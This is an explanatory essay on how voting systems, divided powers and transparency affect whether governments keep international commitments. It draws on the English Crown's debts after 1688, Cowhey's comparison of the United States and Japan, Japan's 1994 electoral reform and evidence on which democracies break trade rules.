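# How domestic political institutions affect whether governments keep international commitments

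## What makes a government's promise to other governments believable?

An international commitment is a promise by one government to others. It can be a binding treaty, a lesser agreement or a public pledge, on anything from tariffs to nuclear warheads. A commitment is credible to the extent that other governments have reason to believe, in advance, that the government making it will keep it. Compliance means doing what was promised, for whatever reason. A government can break a credible promise or keep one that nobody believed. Credibility matters in its own right because other governments act on it. A country that scraps missiles or opens its market in return for a promise has often done its part before it finds out whether the other side will do the same.

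Explanations of credibility often start with the power of other states to retaliate. Domestic institutions may also matter. In *Domestic Institutions and the Credibility of International Commitment*, the political scientist Peter Cowhey (1993) pointed to voting systems, the division of powers and the openness of government.

### Why no court settles the matter

A bank can lend to a stranger because, if the stranger defaults, a court will hear the bank's case and bailiffs will collect the debt. Governments can't rely on either step when another government breaks a promise. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, can hear a dispute only if the states involved consent. Some states consent in advance. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counted 74 of them in February 2026, fewer than 40 per cent of UN members, and 58 of those had attached substantive reservations.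 (Iceland has since consented in advance too, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.) Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom still consents in advance, and Penny doubts that its acceptance has any compulsory effect. The United Nations' *Declarations recognizing as compulsory the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists the American and French acceptances as lapsed and has no entry for China or Russia.

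A reservation can prevent a court from ruling on a dispute. In May 1994 Canada made a reservation excluding disputes over its policing of fishing vessels in part of the north-west Atlantic, two days before the law that allowed such policing took effect. The following March, Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued. As Penny recounts, the court held that the reservation barred the case, so it never ruled on whether Canada had broken international law.

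A state that wins a judgment at the International Court of Justice may still not be paid. The court's judgments bind the parties, but enforcement falls to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto it. In 1986 the court ruled against the United States for mining Nicaragua's harbours, among other things. The Chinese legal blog 法律科技故事会 (2026), in *国际法院* ("The International Court of Justice"), recounts that the United States withdrew from compulsory jurisdiction, vetoed enforcement and never paid.

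Weaker states can defy the court too, at least for a while. After it found Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya minority, the country's president signalled resistance to its orders on reparations, safe returns and prosecutions, according to *Myanmar vows to defy 'inappropriate' measures in Rohingya genocide ruling* (Associated Press, 2026). France sought a Security Council meeting in response, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France seeks UN Security Council meeting over Myanmar rejection of ICJ ruling*. China, Russia and the United States, three of the Council's five veto holders, had just stated their view of international courts in the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, which Xinhua (2026) published on 19 November. Their presidents called state consent "of paramount importance" and said that the International Criminal Court, a separate court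 that tries individuals, "and other similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction".

The lack of a reliable enforcer matters because keeping a promise often stops being in its maker's interest. The reward for promising tends to come early, as a loan, a ceasefire or another country's concession. The burden of keeping the promise comes later, perhaps under a different leader. Once a government has the reward, it may prefer to break its word, and a partner who expects this will refuse the deal. So a government that cannot bind itself also loses, because others won't give it what it wants in return for a promise.

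### The English Crown and its lenders

The standard example of a government that made its promises believable comes from public finance. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) asked why the English Crown, an unreliable borrower for most of the seventeenth century, became a reliable one at the end of it.

The early Stuart kings raised much of their credit through forced loans, which they extracted under threat and repaid when it suited them. In 1617 James I took about £100,000 from London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal, and then he stopped paying interest as well. The Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624 and repaid the money only in 1628. In 1672, in the "Stop of the Exchequer", Charles II partly repudiated more than a million pounds of debt.

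Mistreating lenders damages a king's credit, but North and Weingast argue that concern for his reputation restrains him only as long as he cares about the future. A king at war, with his throne at risk, wants money now and thinks little about what loans will cost in ten years. Reputation also restrains a king less when a better lender becomes available. For example, Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

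After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which removed James II, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament had exclusive authority over new taxes and soon gained the right to audit government spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Because Parliament represented people with wealth, the Crown now needed the consent of its creditors' allies to break its promises to those creditors. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Lenders had probably come to see the government as a safer borrower, since they lent it far more at lower rates. These limits on the king's power also helped William III pay for a major war against France.

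Historians disagree about how far Parliament explains this. Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century and moved with Dutch rates. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, gives more weight to a stable coalition of elites than to secure property rights. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends 1688 as a turning point but stresses a different mechanism, Parliament's new practice of granting taxes for short periods. He estimates that the revenue Parliament could threaten to cut off was about 7 per cent of annual income under James II and 69 per cent under William and Mary.

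Even on a generous reading, the example applies only partly to diplomacy. Parliament protected lenders because they had a voice in it, but foreign governments have no seats in one another's legislatures. A check on the leader helps them only if powerful groups inside the country, such as exporters who would suffer in a trade war, have their own reasons to want the promise kept.

### From negotiation to exit

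A treaty passes through several stages and can fail at any of them. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules for treaties. It applies to written agreements between states under international law, so it normally doesn't cover a leader's public pledge.

States finish negotiating a treaty when they adopt its text, which requires unanimous consent or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote unless they choose another rule. They then sign the treaty, which is sometimes enough to bind them, but many treaties also require ratification, the formal step by which a state accepts the treaty as binding. Between signing and ratifying, a state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Domestic law determines who must approve ratification. Often it is the legislature,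 and in the United States it is the Senate, by a two-thirds vote. A negotiator may therefore make a promise in good faith that politicians at home later refuse to approve.

The treaty then enters into force on the terms the negotiating states agreed or, if they agreed on none, once all of them have consented to be bound. States adopted the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. The parties then implement the treaty through laws, budgets and orders. They must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. If a president ratifies a treaty and the legislature then withholds the money to carry it out, the country is still in breach.

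The last possible stage is exit. A party may leave only as the treaty or the Convention allows. Lawful withdrawal is not a breach, but that may be little comfort to a partner that has already dismantled something in reliance on the treaty. Outsiders judging a government's credibility therefore have to consider the risk of lawful withdrawal as well as breach.

### Who governs, and how voters choose them

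Countries differ in whose agreement a leader needs at these stages. In a presidential system, such as that of the United States or Brazil, voters elect the executive and the legislature separately, and neither branch can normally dismiss the other. In a parliamentary system, such as that of the United Kingdom or Japan, the government needs the legislature's confidence to stay in office. A prime minister with a solid majority can usually pass the laws that a treaty requires, while a president may have to get them through a legislature full of opponents.

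*Divided powers* means that separate bodies must agree before policy changes, whichever parties control them, while *divided government* means that different parties control the executive and the legislature. The United States always has divided powers but has divided government only after some elections. A veto player is any person or body whose consent is needed to change policy. Parliamentary systems can also have veto players, such as a small coalition party that could bring down the government by leaving.

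In a majoritarian voting system, the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its seat. A proportional system gives parties seats roughly in line with their share of the vote. Suppose three parties win 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the vote in each of 100 districts. The first party takes all 100 seats under majoritarian rules, while under proportional rules the parties get 40, 35 and 25 seats, and two of them will probably have to govern together. Real results are less extreme because support for a party varies from place to place. Either voting system can be combined with a parliamentary or a presidential government. Britain and the Netherlands both have parliamentary systems, but Britain's elections are majoritarian and the Netherlands' are proportional. Brazil elects a president alongside a proportional lower house.

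### When breaking a promise pays

A simple inequality shows where each of these institutions could make a difference. Let G be what a leader gains by breaking a promise, and q the chance that others notice the breach. If they do notice, the leader suffers a loss E at home and a loss F abroad. Breaking the promise then pays when

G > q(E + F)

The leader must also be able to act without a veto player's consent.

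In an invented example where G = 10, E = 15 and F = 10, the two losses total 25, so the leader expects to benefit from breaking the promise only if q, the chance of discovery, is below 10/25, or 0.4. If q is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 7.5, less than the gain of 10, so the leader breaks the promise. If q is 50 per cent, the expected loss rises to 12.5 and the leader keeps it.

E depends partly on voters and the voting system. It includes audience costs, the support a leader loses at home for going back on a public commitment. The voting system affects who can remove a leader from office, and those people may care a great deal about the promise or not at all. If nobody at home cares, E is zero, and the leader in the example gains by breaking the promise at any q below 1. E can be negative if voters approve of the breach. At an E of −5, the leader gains even if everyone is watching.

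Transparency, meaning how easily outsiders can learn what a government has decided and is doing, affects q, the chance that a broken promise is discovered. Published budgets, legislative hearings and a free press all make discovery more likely. So does verification, the gathering of evidence on whether a party is keeping a specific promise. But because q multiplies the losses that follow discovery, transparency does little to deter a government from breaking its promise if those losses are small.

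Divided powers can limit a leader's ability to break a promise. Suppose q is only 0.2 and the leader wants to break the promise, but doing so means repealing a law. If the legislature refuses, the promise survives. This doesn't prevent violations that require no new law, which may include a secret weapons programme and do include quietly failing to send inspectors. A legislature or other veto player can also block legislation needed to keep a promise, so veto players are better at protecting promises to leave things as they are than promises to change something.

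The inequality uses the same q for E and F, though a foreign intelligence service may spot a breach that voters never hear about, in which case the leader suffers F but not E. It also treats a loss next year as equal to a loss today, whereas the kings at war in North and Weingast's account gave future losses less weight. If a desperate leader counts future losses at half their value, the 25 in the example falls to 12.5 and the threshold for q rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so safeguards that are adequate in quiet times can fail in a crisis.

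Outsiders also cannot observe G, E or F directly. They have to guess at them from what they can see, including a country's institutions and its record. But a government with nothing to gain from cheating will keep its promise whatever the other terms are, and states tend to join agreements they would have kept anyway (the selection problem). A long history of compliance may therefore be weak evidence of how the same government would behave if G became large.

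## Why might American promises have been more believable than Japanese ones?

After 1688, lenders to the English Crown had allies in Parliament who could stop the Crown from defaulting. Cowhey looked for similar protection in the domestic politics of great powers. He compared the United States after 1945, when many countries came to rely on its trade and defence promises, with Japan, whose future role as a leading power was under debate in the early 1990s.

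He studied multilateral regimes, which are sets of rules that apply in the same way to every member. Examples include NATO, the western military alliance, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the rules for much of world trade until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995.

### Why the threat of retaliation isn't enough

A great power can often rewrite or ignore a rule it dislikes because other countries have little to threaten it with, so its F in the inequality above is small. Multilateral rules weaken the threat further. When two countries trade favours, either can withdraw its favour if the other cheats. Under GATT, a tariff cut for one member normally goes to all of them, so members can't easily tie each cut to a favour in return.

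The "folk theorem" of game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, shows that players who meet repeatedly can keep cooperating, as long as each can tell whether the other acted in good faith and can stop cooperating if not. But Cowhey also noted that the theorem allows outcomes in which players cheat often, and that cheating is hard to define in practice.

Leaders of smaller countries have to justify a multilateral bargain to opponents at home, who will complain about what the country is giving up. Without a believable promise from a great power, these leaders have little to show in return. Cowhey therefore expected few countries to offer an international regime more than token support without such promises.

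He therefore looked for domestic reasons why a great power would keep its promises. Voters may reward politicians for providing collective goods such as security or open trade, which the whole population shares, unlike favours for particular groups. Separate bodies may have to agree before policy can change. Foreigners may also be able to see what the government is doing.

### The United States after 1945

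Elections to the House of Representatives are majoritarian, with one member per district. This favours two large parties, each of which needs support across many kinds of district. Cowhey assumed that voters put little effort into learning about foreign policy, since a single vote rarely changes anything. On issues they know little about, they rely on a party's reputation, which depends on its past performance. A member of Congress from Ohio therefore has a stake in whether the country trusts the party with war and the economy, even if voters in the district know nothing about a particular treaty. Presidents have an even greater stake, because voters know whom to credit or blame for foreign policy.

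This incentive is limited because members of Congress also win votes by doing favours for constituents, and Cowhey acknowledged that such favours had become more important since the 1960s. It is also unclear whether foreign policy decided elections. Two authors he cited thought that President Truman's cooperation with Republicans on foreign policy had helped him in 1948, but that domestic policy won him the election.

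The argument from divided powers depends less on voters. A president who wants to repeal a law needs Congress to agree, and Congress needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Many American commitments rested on laws and treaties, so Cowhey concluded that a major reversal required a change of party both in the White House and in the congressional majority. The same division makes promises harder to give. In 1948 the United States signed a charter for an International Trade Organization, but Congress never approved it and Truman gave up in 1950. Because Congress sometimes refused, foreign governments could take its approval as evidence that it supported a commitment.

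The Marshall Plan, which paid for much of western Europe's recovery, needed that approval from a Congress controlled by Republicans, while Truman was a Democrat. Humanitarian appeals did not move congressional leaders, but Republicans supported the plan once Truman and the diplomat Dean Acheson linked the aid to fighting communism. By 1948, 30 of the 51 Republican senators reliably supported Truman's foreign policy. The plan's administrators worked in a temporary office outside the State Department, led by the head of Studebaker, an Indiana car company. His job was to run the programme so that Congress would not think it harmed the industrial Midwest. Cowhey argued that this made the plan more credible, presumably because the Midwest had less reason to turn against it.

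Congress also influenced the content of American promises. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who got midwestern Republicans to join the bargain, presented NATO as an organisation for "mutual aid and self help" to assure Congress that the United States would not carry the burden alone. To please Congress, the negotiators who designed the International Monetary Fund gave it less power to supervise countries' economic policies. These concessions weakened the institutions but gave Congress less reason to turn against them.

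Congress could not itself bargain with dozens of governments, yet a president with a free hand might concede more than it wanted. Cowhey described five devices for reconciling the two branches. American policy in these decades, mostly on trade, offers an example of each:

- Congress and the president could create a new agency that both trusted, as they did for the Marshall Plan.
- They could install "fire alarms", procedures that let people outside government raise a complaint. From 1951 a law allowed American producers to ask the Tariff Commission, a federal agency, to investigate whether a tariff concession was causing them serious injury.
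- They could set "trip wires", limits that trigger a review when policy crosses them. For much of the period the Tariff Commission estimated how far each tariff could fall before it harmed American producers, and a president who went below that "peril point" had to explain himself to Congress.
- They could impose time limits. The trade act of 1934 let the president negotiate tariff cuts for three years, after which he had to ask Congress for a renewal.
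- They could give affected interests a seat in decisions. The Trade Act of 1974 put representatives of industry, labour and farming on committees that advise American negotiators.

These devices had mixed effects for foreign governments. They made Congress more willing to delegate authority to the president, since it would hear early if something went wrong. But an industry that proved injury could get a tariff concession suspended, and trading partners could not be sure that Congress would renew the president's authority. The United States probably made narrower promises so that they would last.

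Foreigners could also judge how much support an American promise had. Citing a history of Anglo-American relations, Cowhey wrote that Britain tracked American opinion polls in 1944, which showed that 71 per cent of people in the Midwest approved of the United Nations. Outsiders had no comparable way to judge Soviet intentions, and he thought that secrecy had consistently damaged Soviet credibility on arms control before the reforms of the late 1980s.

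In 1952 Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress from the Democrats, which met Cowhey's condition for a reversal, yet the United States stayed in NATO and GATT. Many Republican conservatives wanted to limit commitments to Europe and favoured Senator Robert Taft for the presidential nomination. The party's eastern wing blocked him by turning to Dwight Eisenhower, a firm supporter of multilateral commitments. The Republicans' choice of candidate therefore protected those commitments more than the division of powers did. This choice fits Cowhey's claim about elections, since the eastern states mattered greatly in winning the nomination, but fear of the Soviet Union could explain it just as well.

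### Japan before 1994

Japan had about 130 districts for the lower house of its parliament, the Diet, and most of them elected three to five members. Each voter chose one candidate, and the candidates with the most votes won the seats.

Suppose 100,000 people each vote for one candidate in a district with four seats. A candidate with just over 20,000 loyal voters, a fifth of the total, is certain to win a seat, because four rivals can't each get 20,000 of the remaining votes. If the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has 50,000 supporters in the district, it can win two seats, but only if they divide their votes fairly evenly between two candidates. If 40,000 of them choose the same candidate, the other gets 10,000 votes and probably loses.

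The LDP, a conservative party that governed from 1955 to 1993, needed an average of about two winners per district for a majority. Its candidates therefore competed against one another, and the party's name and policies did not help voters choose between them. An LDP politician who had shared a district with two others told the political scientist Amy Catalinac that candidates promised a road, a harbour or help in getting a son into university. Under those rules, the politician said, "talking about 'the defense of Japan' didn't make anyone happy". Hugo Dobson (2019), in a review of Catalinac's book *Electoral Reform and National Security in Japan*, repeats a voter's complaint to Katō Kōichi, a senior LDP politician, that the foreign policy work was fine but the area needed an airport.

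Cowhey added that foreign policy and defence brought in little campaign money. The main opposition party, the Socialists, usually ran only one candidate per district. This kept their sitting members safe but made a majority impossible, so the LDP had little fear of losing office over a broken international promise. In the inequality, E, the leader's loss at home, was close to zero for most promises. It was probably negative for a promise to admit foreign rice, since farmers would have rewarded the LDP for breaking it.

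Japan also lacked a separately elected executive and legislature that could block each other. The LDP controlled the lower house, which held most of the power, and chose the prime minister. Prime ministers were still constrained by groups of LDP members who looked after particular industries and could block change, which they did mainly to protect those industries. Such veto players make it harder to keep a promise to open a market.

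Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and says that the country will not maintain armed forces. Governments interpreted it as allowing forces only for self-defence, and amending it requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses and a referendum. Neighbours therefore had good reason to believe that Japan would not attack them, but allies had little reason to expect it to fight beside them. In the 1991 Gulf War, Japan contributed about $13 billion but no combat troops.

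Outsiders also found Japanese economic policy hard to follow. Trade ministry officials steered companies through informal advice, known as "administrative guidance", so foreign exporters could not always tell from the tariff schedule why nobody in Japan would buy a product. According to Cowhey, LDP leaders seldom gave officials detailed instructions and often signalled only the limits of policy and whom it should reward.

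This account assumes that politicians controlled the officials. Cowhey acknowledged that many specialists believed the opposite. If they were right, a new voting system would do little for Japan's credibility, because the officials making policy were not elected.

### What changed with the voting system

Japan soon changed its electoral system, which made it possible to test Cowhey's argument. The LDP lost power in 1993, and the coalition that replaced it passed a new electoral law in 1994. From the October 1996 election, voters chose 300 members in single-member districts and 200 by proportional representation in regional blocs. LDP candidates no longer ran against one another in the districts. A candidate with one serious rival now needed about half the votes, which is hard to get through personal favours alone. If Cowhey was right about elections, LDP politicians should have begun to talk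 more about collective goods.

Catalinac (2016), in *Electoral Reform and National Security in Japan*, examined whether they did. Her ideal experiment would have randomly assigned candidates to the two kinds of district, then had each write whatever they liked to voters, alone and on the same size of paper. Japanese law comes close to the second part. It severely restricts campaigning, but each candidate produces a manifesto, which the local electoral commission must deliver to every registered voter. Catalinac explains that this makes the manifestos comparable across places and years.

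Catalinac collected 7,497 candidate manifestos from the eight lower-house elections between 1986 and 2009, five of which took place under the new rules. Many politicians ran repeatedly, so the manifestos cover 3,303 people, according to *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (2020), which reuses the data. She applied a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. She then classified the topics as "pork", meaning benefits for a particular district or group, or as policy for the whole country, which included national security.

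Under the old rules, LDP candidates relied mainly on pork-barrel spending, and their manifestos contained almost no national security policy. After the reform, candidates shifted to national policy, including security. Catalinac also found signs that politicians with security expertise had tended to hide it under the old system. In early 1997, three months after the first election under the new rules, LDP politicians began to form parliamentary groups on security and to seek publicity for their views on it.

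Catalinac concluded in her book that electoral strategy explained the change best, after checking it and other explanations against opinion polls and the topics of 126,275 petitions that voters had sent to the Diet. Growing danger to Japan does not explain the change well because, as Catalinac (2013) pointed out in *Not made in China*, LDP politicians had largely ignored the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1994 and China's missile launches near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. She also found that candidates' positions had become more dovish between 1996 and 2005, so a nationalist turn does not explain the change well either.

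Other work on manifestos supports parts of this. Cowhey's argument implies that single-member districts push parties towards the broad middle of the electorate. Using the same manifestos, Catalinac (2017), in *Positioning under Alternative Electoral Systems*, found that candidates in the same district took more similar positions under the new rules than under the old ones. Müller and Fujimura (2024), in *Campaign communication and legislative leadership*, classified more than 46,900 statements from 1,270 manifestos and found that candidates who emphasised a policy area were more likely to hold a legislative post in it afterwards. But *Between Pork and People*, a study of the LDP's own platforms from 1956 to 2013, found that although the reform had an effect, the balance between favours and policy moved unevenly from decade to decade.

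Catalinac's evidence is good support for the first step in Cowhey's argument, that voting rules affect politicians' interest in collective goods. It doesn't show that Japan kept more of its promises after changing its voting system, which she did not measure, or that anyone trusted it more. She notes that even the effect on security policy is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what Japan would have done under its old voting system.

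Politicians can also pay attention to security without making their country a better partner. Many Japanese politicians took up the cases of citizens whom North Korea had abducted decades earlier, or the treatment of the Second World War in school textbooks. Catalinac argued in a 2013 essay that most of the issues they chose were making it harder for Japan to meet new threats. Attention can even make cooperation politically riskier. In 2012 Toru Hashimoto, the leader of a new party, suggested that Japan and South Korea jointly manage a group of islands that both countries claim. Catalinac recounts that members of his own party attacked the idea at once, and one warned him that territorial disputes were "the lifeblood of politicians these days".

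According to Catalinac, the reform also made security policy easier to make. This is awkward for Cowhey's argument, because a government that can take on new commitments more easily can also drop old ones more easily. In 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 to let Japan help defend an ally under attack, without amending the constitution. That gave American officials more reason to count on Japanese help, but it gave neighbours who had relied on the old reading less reason to trust Article 9. Agreement between the parties may now partly replace legal obstacles in keeping policy stable. Before the election in early 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations noted how little the parties disagreed about defence (*Japan's 2026 Election*, 2026).

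### An explanation from Japanese norms

Voting rules may not have been the main reason Japan was slow to open its markets. Cortell and Davis (2005), in *When norms clash*, attribute the delay largely to norms, meaning shared ideas about appropriate behaviour. Since the nineteenth century, Japanese elites had believed that a country without strong industries would fall under foreign domination. They therefore saw protecting Japan's industries as a matter of national security, and this view conflicted with GATT's principle of freer trade.

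They judged the standing of GATT's principle by what officials said they intended to do and by whether laws and agencies supported it. Japan joined GATT in 1955 without revising the laws that contradicted it. By the 1970s its tariffs were among the lowest in the world, but many less visible barriers remained, and its trading partners demanded the removal of 92 of them. Goods from industrial countries made up only 20 per cent of Japanese imports in 1977, against 53 per cent for the United States and 66 per cent for West Germany. (The comparison exaggerates the effect of the barriers, since Japan has to import nearly all its oil.)

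Cortell and Davis found that the principle gained ground in the early 1980s, the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. In the first two periods the United States and the European Community were threatening to restrict Japanese exports. Keidanren, the main federation of large companies, feared for its members' foreign sales and lobbied the government to open the market. In the early 1980s the government created a trade ombudsman to whom Japanese and foreign firms could complain about barriers. The office resembled an American fire alarm. By April 1999 it had heard 592 complaints and made improvements in response to 197.

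These dates are a problem for an explanation that relies mainly on the voting system, because much of the opening took place under the old system. In December 1993 Japan agreed to admit foreign rice, starting at 4 per cent of domestic consumption in 1995 and rising to 8 per cent by 2000. Every member of the lower house at the time had won their seat under the old system. The Diet approved the WTO agreement a year later, almost two years before the first election under the new voting system.

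Yet Cowhey would have expected some of what Cortell and Davis describe. LDP members with ties to particular industries cut back a market-opening programme in 1985. The number of regulations grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1985 and 1992, even as government committees looked for ways to reduce it. After the government gave up most of its disputed farm quotas, the LDP lost its upper-house majority in 1989, although a new sales tax and a bribery scandal also hurt it. Farmers' beliefs about food security and their power over LDP candidates both favoured protecting agriculture, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Cortell and Davis set out to form hypotheses about norms, not to test them.

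Japan's trade history shows how compliance can improve while credibility stays low. If the United States had to threaten Japan before each round of opening, Japan was responding to a rise in F, the loss it would suffer abroad, and its partners had little reason to expect the next promise to hold without another threat. Japan's record after 1994 is more encouraging. When it lost a WTO case over its quarantine rules in 1998, it removed the offending procedures. It also brought 11 complaints of its own in about a decade, compared with five in its whole time under GATT.

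### How far two countries can take the argument

The United States had single-member districts, divided powers and open government, while Japan, as Cowhey described it, had none of them. If American promises were more believable, we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible, or whether all three were necessary. The countries also differed in military power and in the outcome of the Second World War. Cowhey used the cases to illustrate his argument, and said that his article could not determine the relative importance of domestic and international causes. Japan's reform helps separate the possible causes because it changed the voting system but kept parliamentary government. However, it is a single case from a decade when Japan's economy and party system were both in upheaval. Comparisons across more countries don't all support Cowhey's view of elections. The political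 scientist Stephanie Rickard later found that governments in majoritarian systems broke trade rules more often than those in proportional ones.

The American case covers only the years from 1945 to the early 1970s. For most of that time the United States wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union and had the world's most competitive industries, so it had little to gain from abandoning NATO or GATT. Its good record in those years is therefore weak evidence that its institutions made its promises believable. Those institutions also did not stop President Nixon from breaking a promise central to the postwar monetary system. In August 1971, with American gold reserves running down, he stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold without first consulting Congress or the allies. Later presidents have withdrawn from entire treaties on their own.

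## Do some voting systems make it more rewarding to keep a promise?

Many international promises benefit a large number of people slightly but impose heavy losses on a few. If a government agrees to stop subsidising steel, each taxpayer saves a small sum, while a steelworks may have to close. How the government weighs these groups depends partly on how many seats each can help it win, which in turn depends on the voting system. Cowhey expected single-member districts to favour the broad public, but some of the best evidence from trade suggests the opposite.

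### A ban on subsidies under two voting systems

Imagine a country with 1 million voters and 100 seats in parliament, which has promised its trading partners not to subsidise steel. The industry employs 20,000 voters. An illegal subsidy would be worth $5,000 a year to each of them and cost each voter $100 in tax. Party A won 49 seats at the last election and party B won 51. Party A is considering whether to campaign for the subsidy anyway.

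Suppose one steelworker in five would switch from B to A to get the subsidy. Other voters have much less at stake, so only one in a hundred would switch from A to B over it. A would gain 4,000 votes and lose 9,800.

Under proportional representation, A's share of the vote would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. That could lose A a seat, so it has good reason to keep the promise.

Under majoritarian rules, it matters where the voters live. Suppose there are 100 districts of 10,000 voters, and all the steelworkers live in four of them, 5,000 in each. B won each of these four by 1,000 votes. The subsidy wins over 1,000 steelworkers to A in each of the four and loses it only 50 of their neighbours, so A takes all four seats. A loses 100 votes in every other district, but it loses no seats there if it won its own comfortably. A then has fewer votes nationally but 53 seats instead of 49, enough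 to form a government and break the promise.

In the extreme case, a party can win a majority of seats with about a quarter of the national vote, by taking just over half the votes in just over half the districts. Small districts also give a local industry more weight. A factory's 100 workers make up 10 per cent of a district of 1,000 voters but only 0.1 per cent of a district of 100,000. A district's only representative can also claim credit for a subsidy more easily than one of several representatives can.

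### Which democracies break trade rules?

American steel policy in 2002 resembled party A's strategy. In his 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush courted voters in Ohio and West Virginia by pledging support for their steelmakers. In March 2002, with control of the House of Representatives at stake that November, his administration put 30 per cent tariffs on steel imports. The WTO ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and China, the European Union and Japan announced they would retaliate. Bush lifted the tariffs the following month. E, the leader's loss at home from breaking an international promise, was probably negative in the steel states, so the pressure to comply had to come from abroad.

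In *Democratic differences* (2010), the political scientist Stephanie Rickard used this case to illustrate a wider pattern. She studied 40 well-established democracies that belonged to GATT or the WTO between 1980 and 2003. She measured violations by counting the complaints that other members filed each year accusing a country of illegally favouring a particular industry. She left out disputes over other matters, such as Nicaragua's 1985 complaint about an American trade embargo, and counted a measure once even if several countries complained about it. A complaint doesn't prove a violation, but complainants win about 90 per cent of WTO cases.

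Rickard controlled for the size of each economy, income per person, growth, exports and the change from GATT to the WTO. She also controlled for whether a country had filed a complaint of its own the year before, since some complaints are retaliation.

Majoritarian countries were nearly 7 percentage points more likely than proportional ones to violate the rules in a given year, and their expected number of violations was four times as high. Complaints about such violations were rare, however, averaging only 0.17 per country a year, or about one every six years. Countries with single-member districts had 186 per cent more expected complaints than countries with an average of seven seats per district. The United States, a frequent defendant, does not explain the pattern, because the estimated effect of majoritarian rules rose slightly when Rickard excluded it.

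The result was weaker in a sample of 54 countries that included less established democracies. The gap between voting systems shrank to nearly 4 percentage points and was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than usual. The number of seats per district no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Using complaints to measure breaches could also bias the comparison, because governments don't challenge every breach and may prefer to sue large, rich countries whose markets matter to their exporters. Rickard controlled for size and income, and argued that a country's voting system was unlikely to affect the decision to sue it. The European Union poses a harder problem, because many proportional democracies belong to it and complaints about their policies often name the EU instead. Rickard excluded those complaints unless it was very clear which member was responsible,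 which may make proportional countries look more law-abiding than they are. However, her results held when she controlled for EU membership.

### Can Cowhey and Rickard both be right?

These findings conflict with Cowhey's view that single-member districts make politicians care about collective goods such as open trade.

Cowhey and Rickard reach conflicting conclusions partly because they compared different systems. Cowhey contrasted American elections with Japan's old system, in which candidates from the same party competed for personal votes. Rickard compared majoritarian systems with proportional ones. Single-member districts could reward governments for keeping promises more than Japan's old system did, but less than proportional representation does. Catalinac's evidence from Japan's reform is consistent with that ranking but can't confirm it, because the reform introduced single-member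 and proportional seats at the same time.

Cowhey and Rickard also studied different kinds of promise. Cowhey asked whether a great power would stay committed to NATO or GATT as a whole, while Rickard counted breaches of particular rules by countries that remained members. The United States stayed in the WTO while it protected steel. A party that wants a national reputation for managing the economy may support open trade in general but still make exceptions for industries in districts it needs to win.

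Close elections can also help consumers. Under majoritarian rules, a small loss of votes can cost a party many seats, so annoying the general public is risky. The political scientists Ronald Rogowski and Mark Kayser, whose work Rickard discusses, made this argument and found higher consumer prices in more proportional systems. The effect on promises may therefore depend on who lives in the swing districts, where either party could win. If party B had held the four steel districts by huge margins, party A would have gained nothing by offering the subsidy.

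Party discipline might explain more of the disagreement. Leaders who control their members can stop them from trading away national policy for local favours. In *Trade and the variety of democratic institutions*, Rogowski (1987) noted that disciplined parties in effect create larger constituencies, because they pursue a national majority. Cowhey's argument works best with disciplined parties. Sean Ehrlich's study of tariffs in 21 rich countries, which Rickard also discusses, found that proportional representation had no robust long-run effect once he controlled for party strength and the numbers of governing parties and districts. But in *A Non-Tariff Protectionist Bias in Majoritarian Politics* (2012), Rickard found that majoritarian governments spent more of their budgets on subsidies even after she controlled for party strength. Discipline probably matters, but it doesn't fully explain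 the disagreement.

### Did trade shape the voting systems?

Countries that depend on trade may have adopted proportional representation because it suited them. Rogowski argued that proportional representation, parliamentary government, strong parties and large districts have "survival value" for rich democracies exposed to trade. In his data, countries that traded more had fewer, larger districts. With T as trade in per cent of national income, his equation for the expected number of districts was

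e^(5.31 − 0.0299T)

A country whose trade equals 20 per cent of its income should have about 111 districts, while one whose trade equals 100 per cent should have about 10. Rogowski acknowledged that his countries were not a random sample.

He also cited early campaigners who thought proportional representation would make policy more stable. The Belgian politician Eugène Goblet d'Alviella expected changes of political direction to become "less frequent and slower". That would reassure a partner who fears a reversal after the next election, but slow change is less welcome when keeping a promise requires reform.

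If dependence on trade leads countries to choose proportional representation, that dependence, rather than the voting system, could be the reason they obey trade rules. Rickard thought this unlikely to explain her results. She cited evidence that protectionist countries were no more likely to choose majoritarian rules, and her findings held when she controlled for when each country had adopted its system. *Trade and the Politics of Electoral Reform* (Becher and Menéndez González 2025) argues that conflict over trade shaped the struggle over voting systems before the First World War. Swiss districts that had supported a protectionist tariff in 1903 later gave less support to proportional representation in referendums. This evidence makes it harder to attribute the whole difference in compliance to voting rules.

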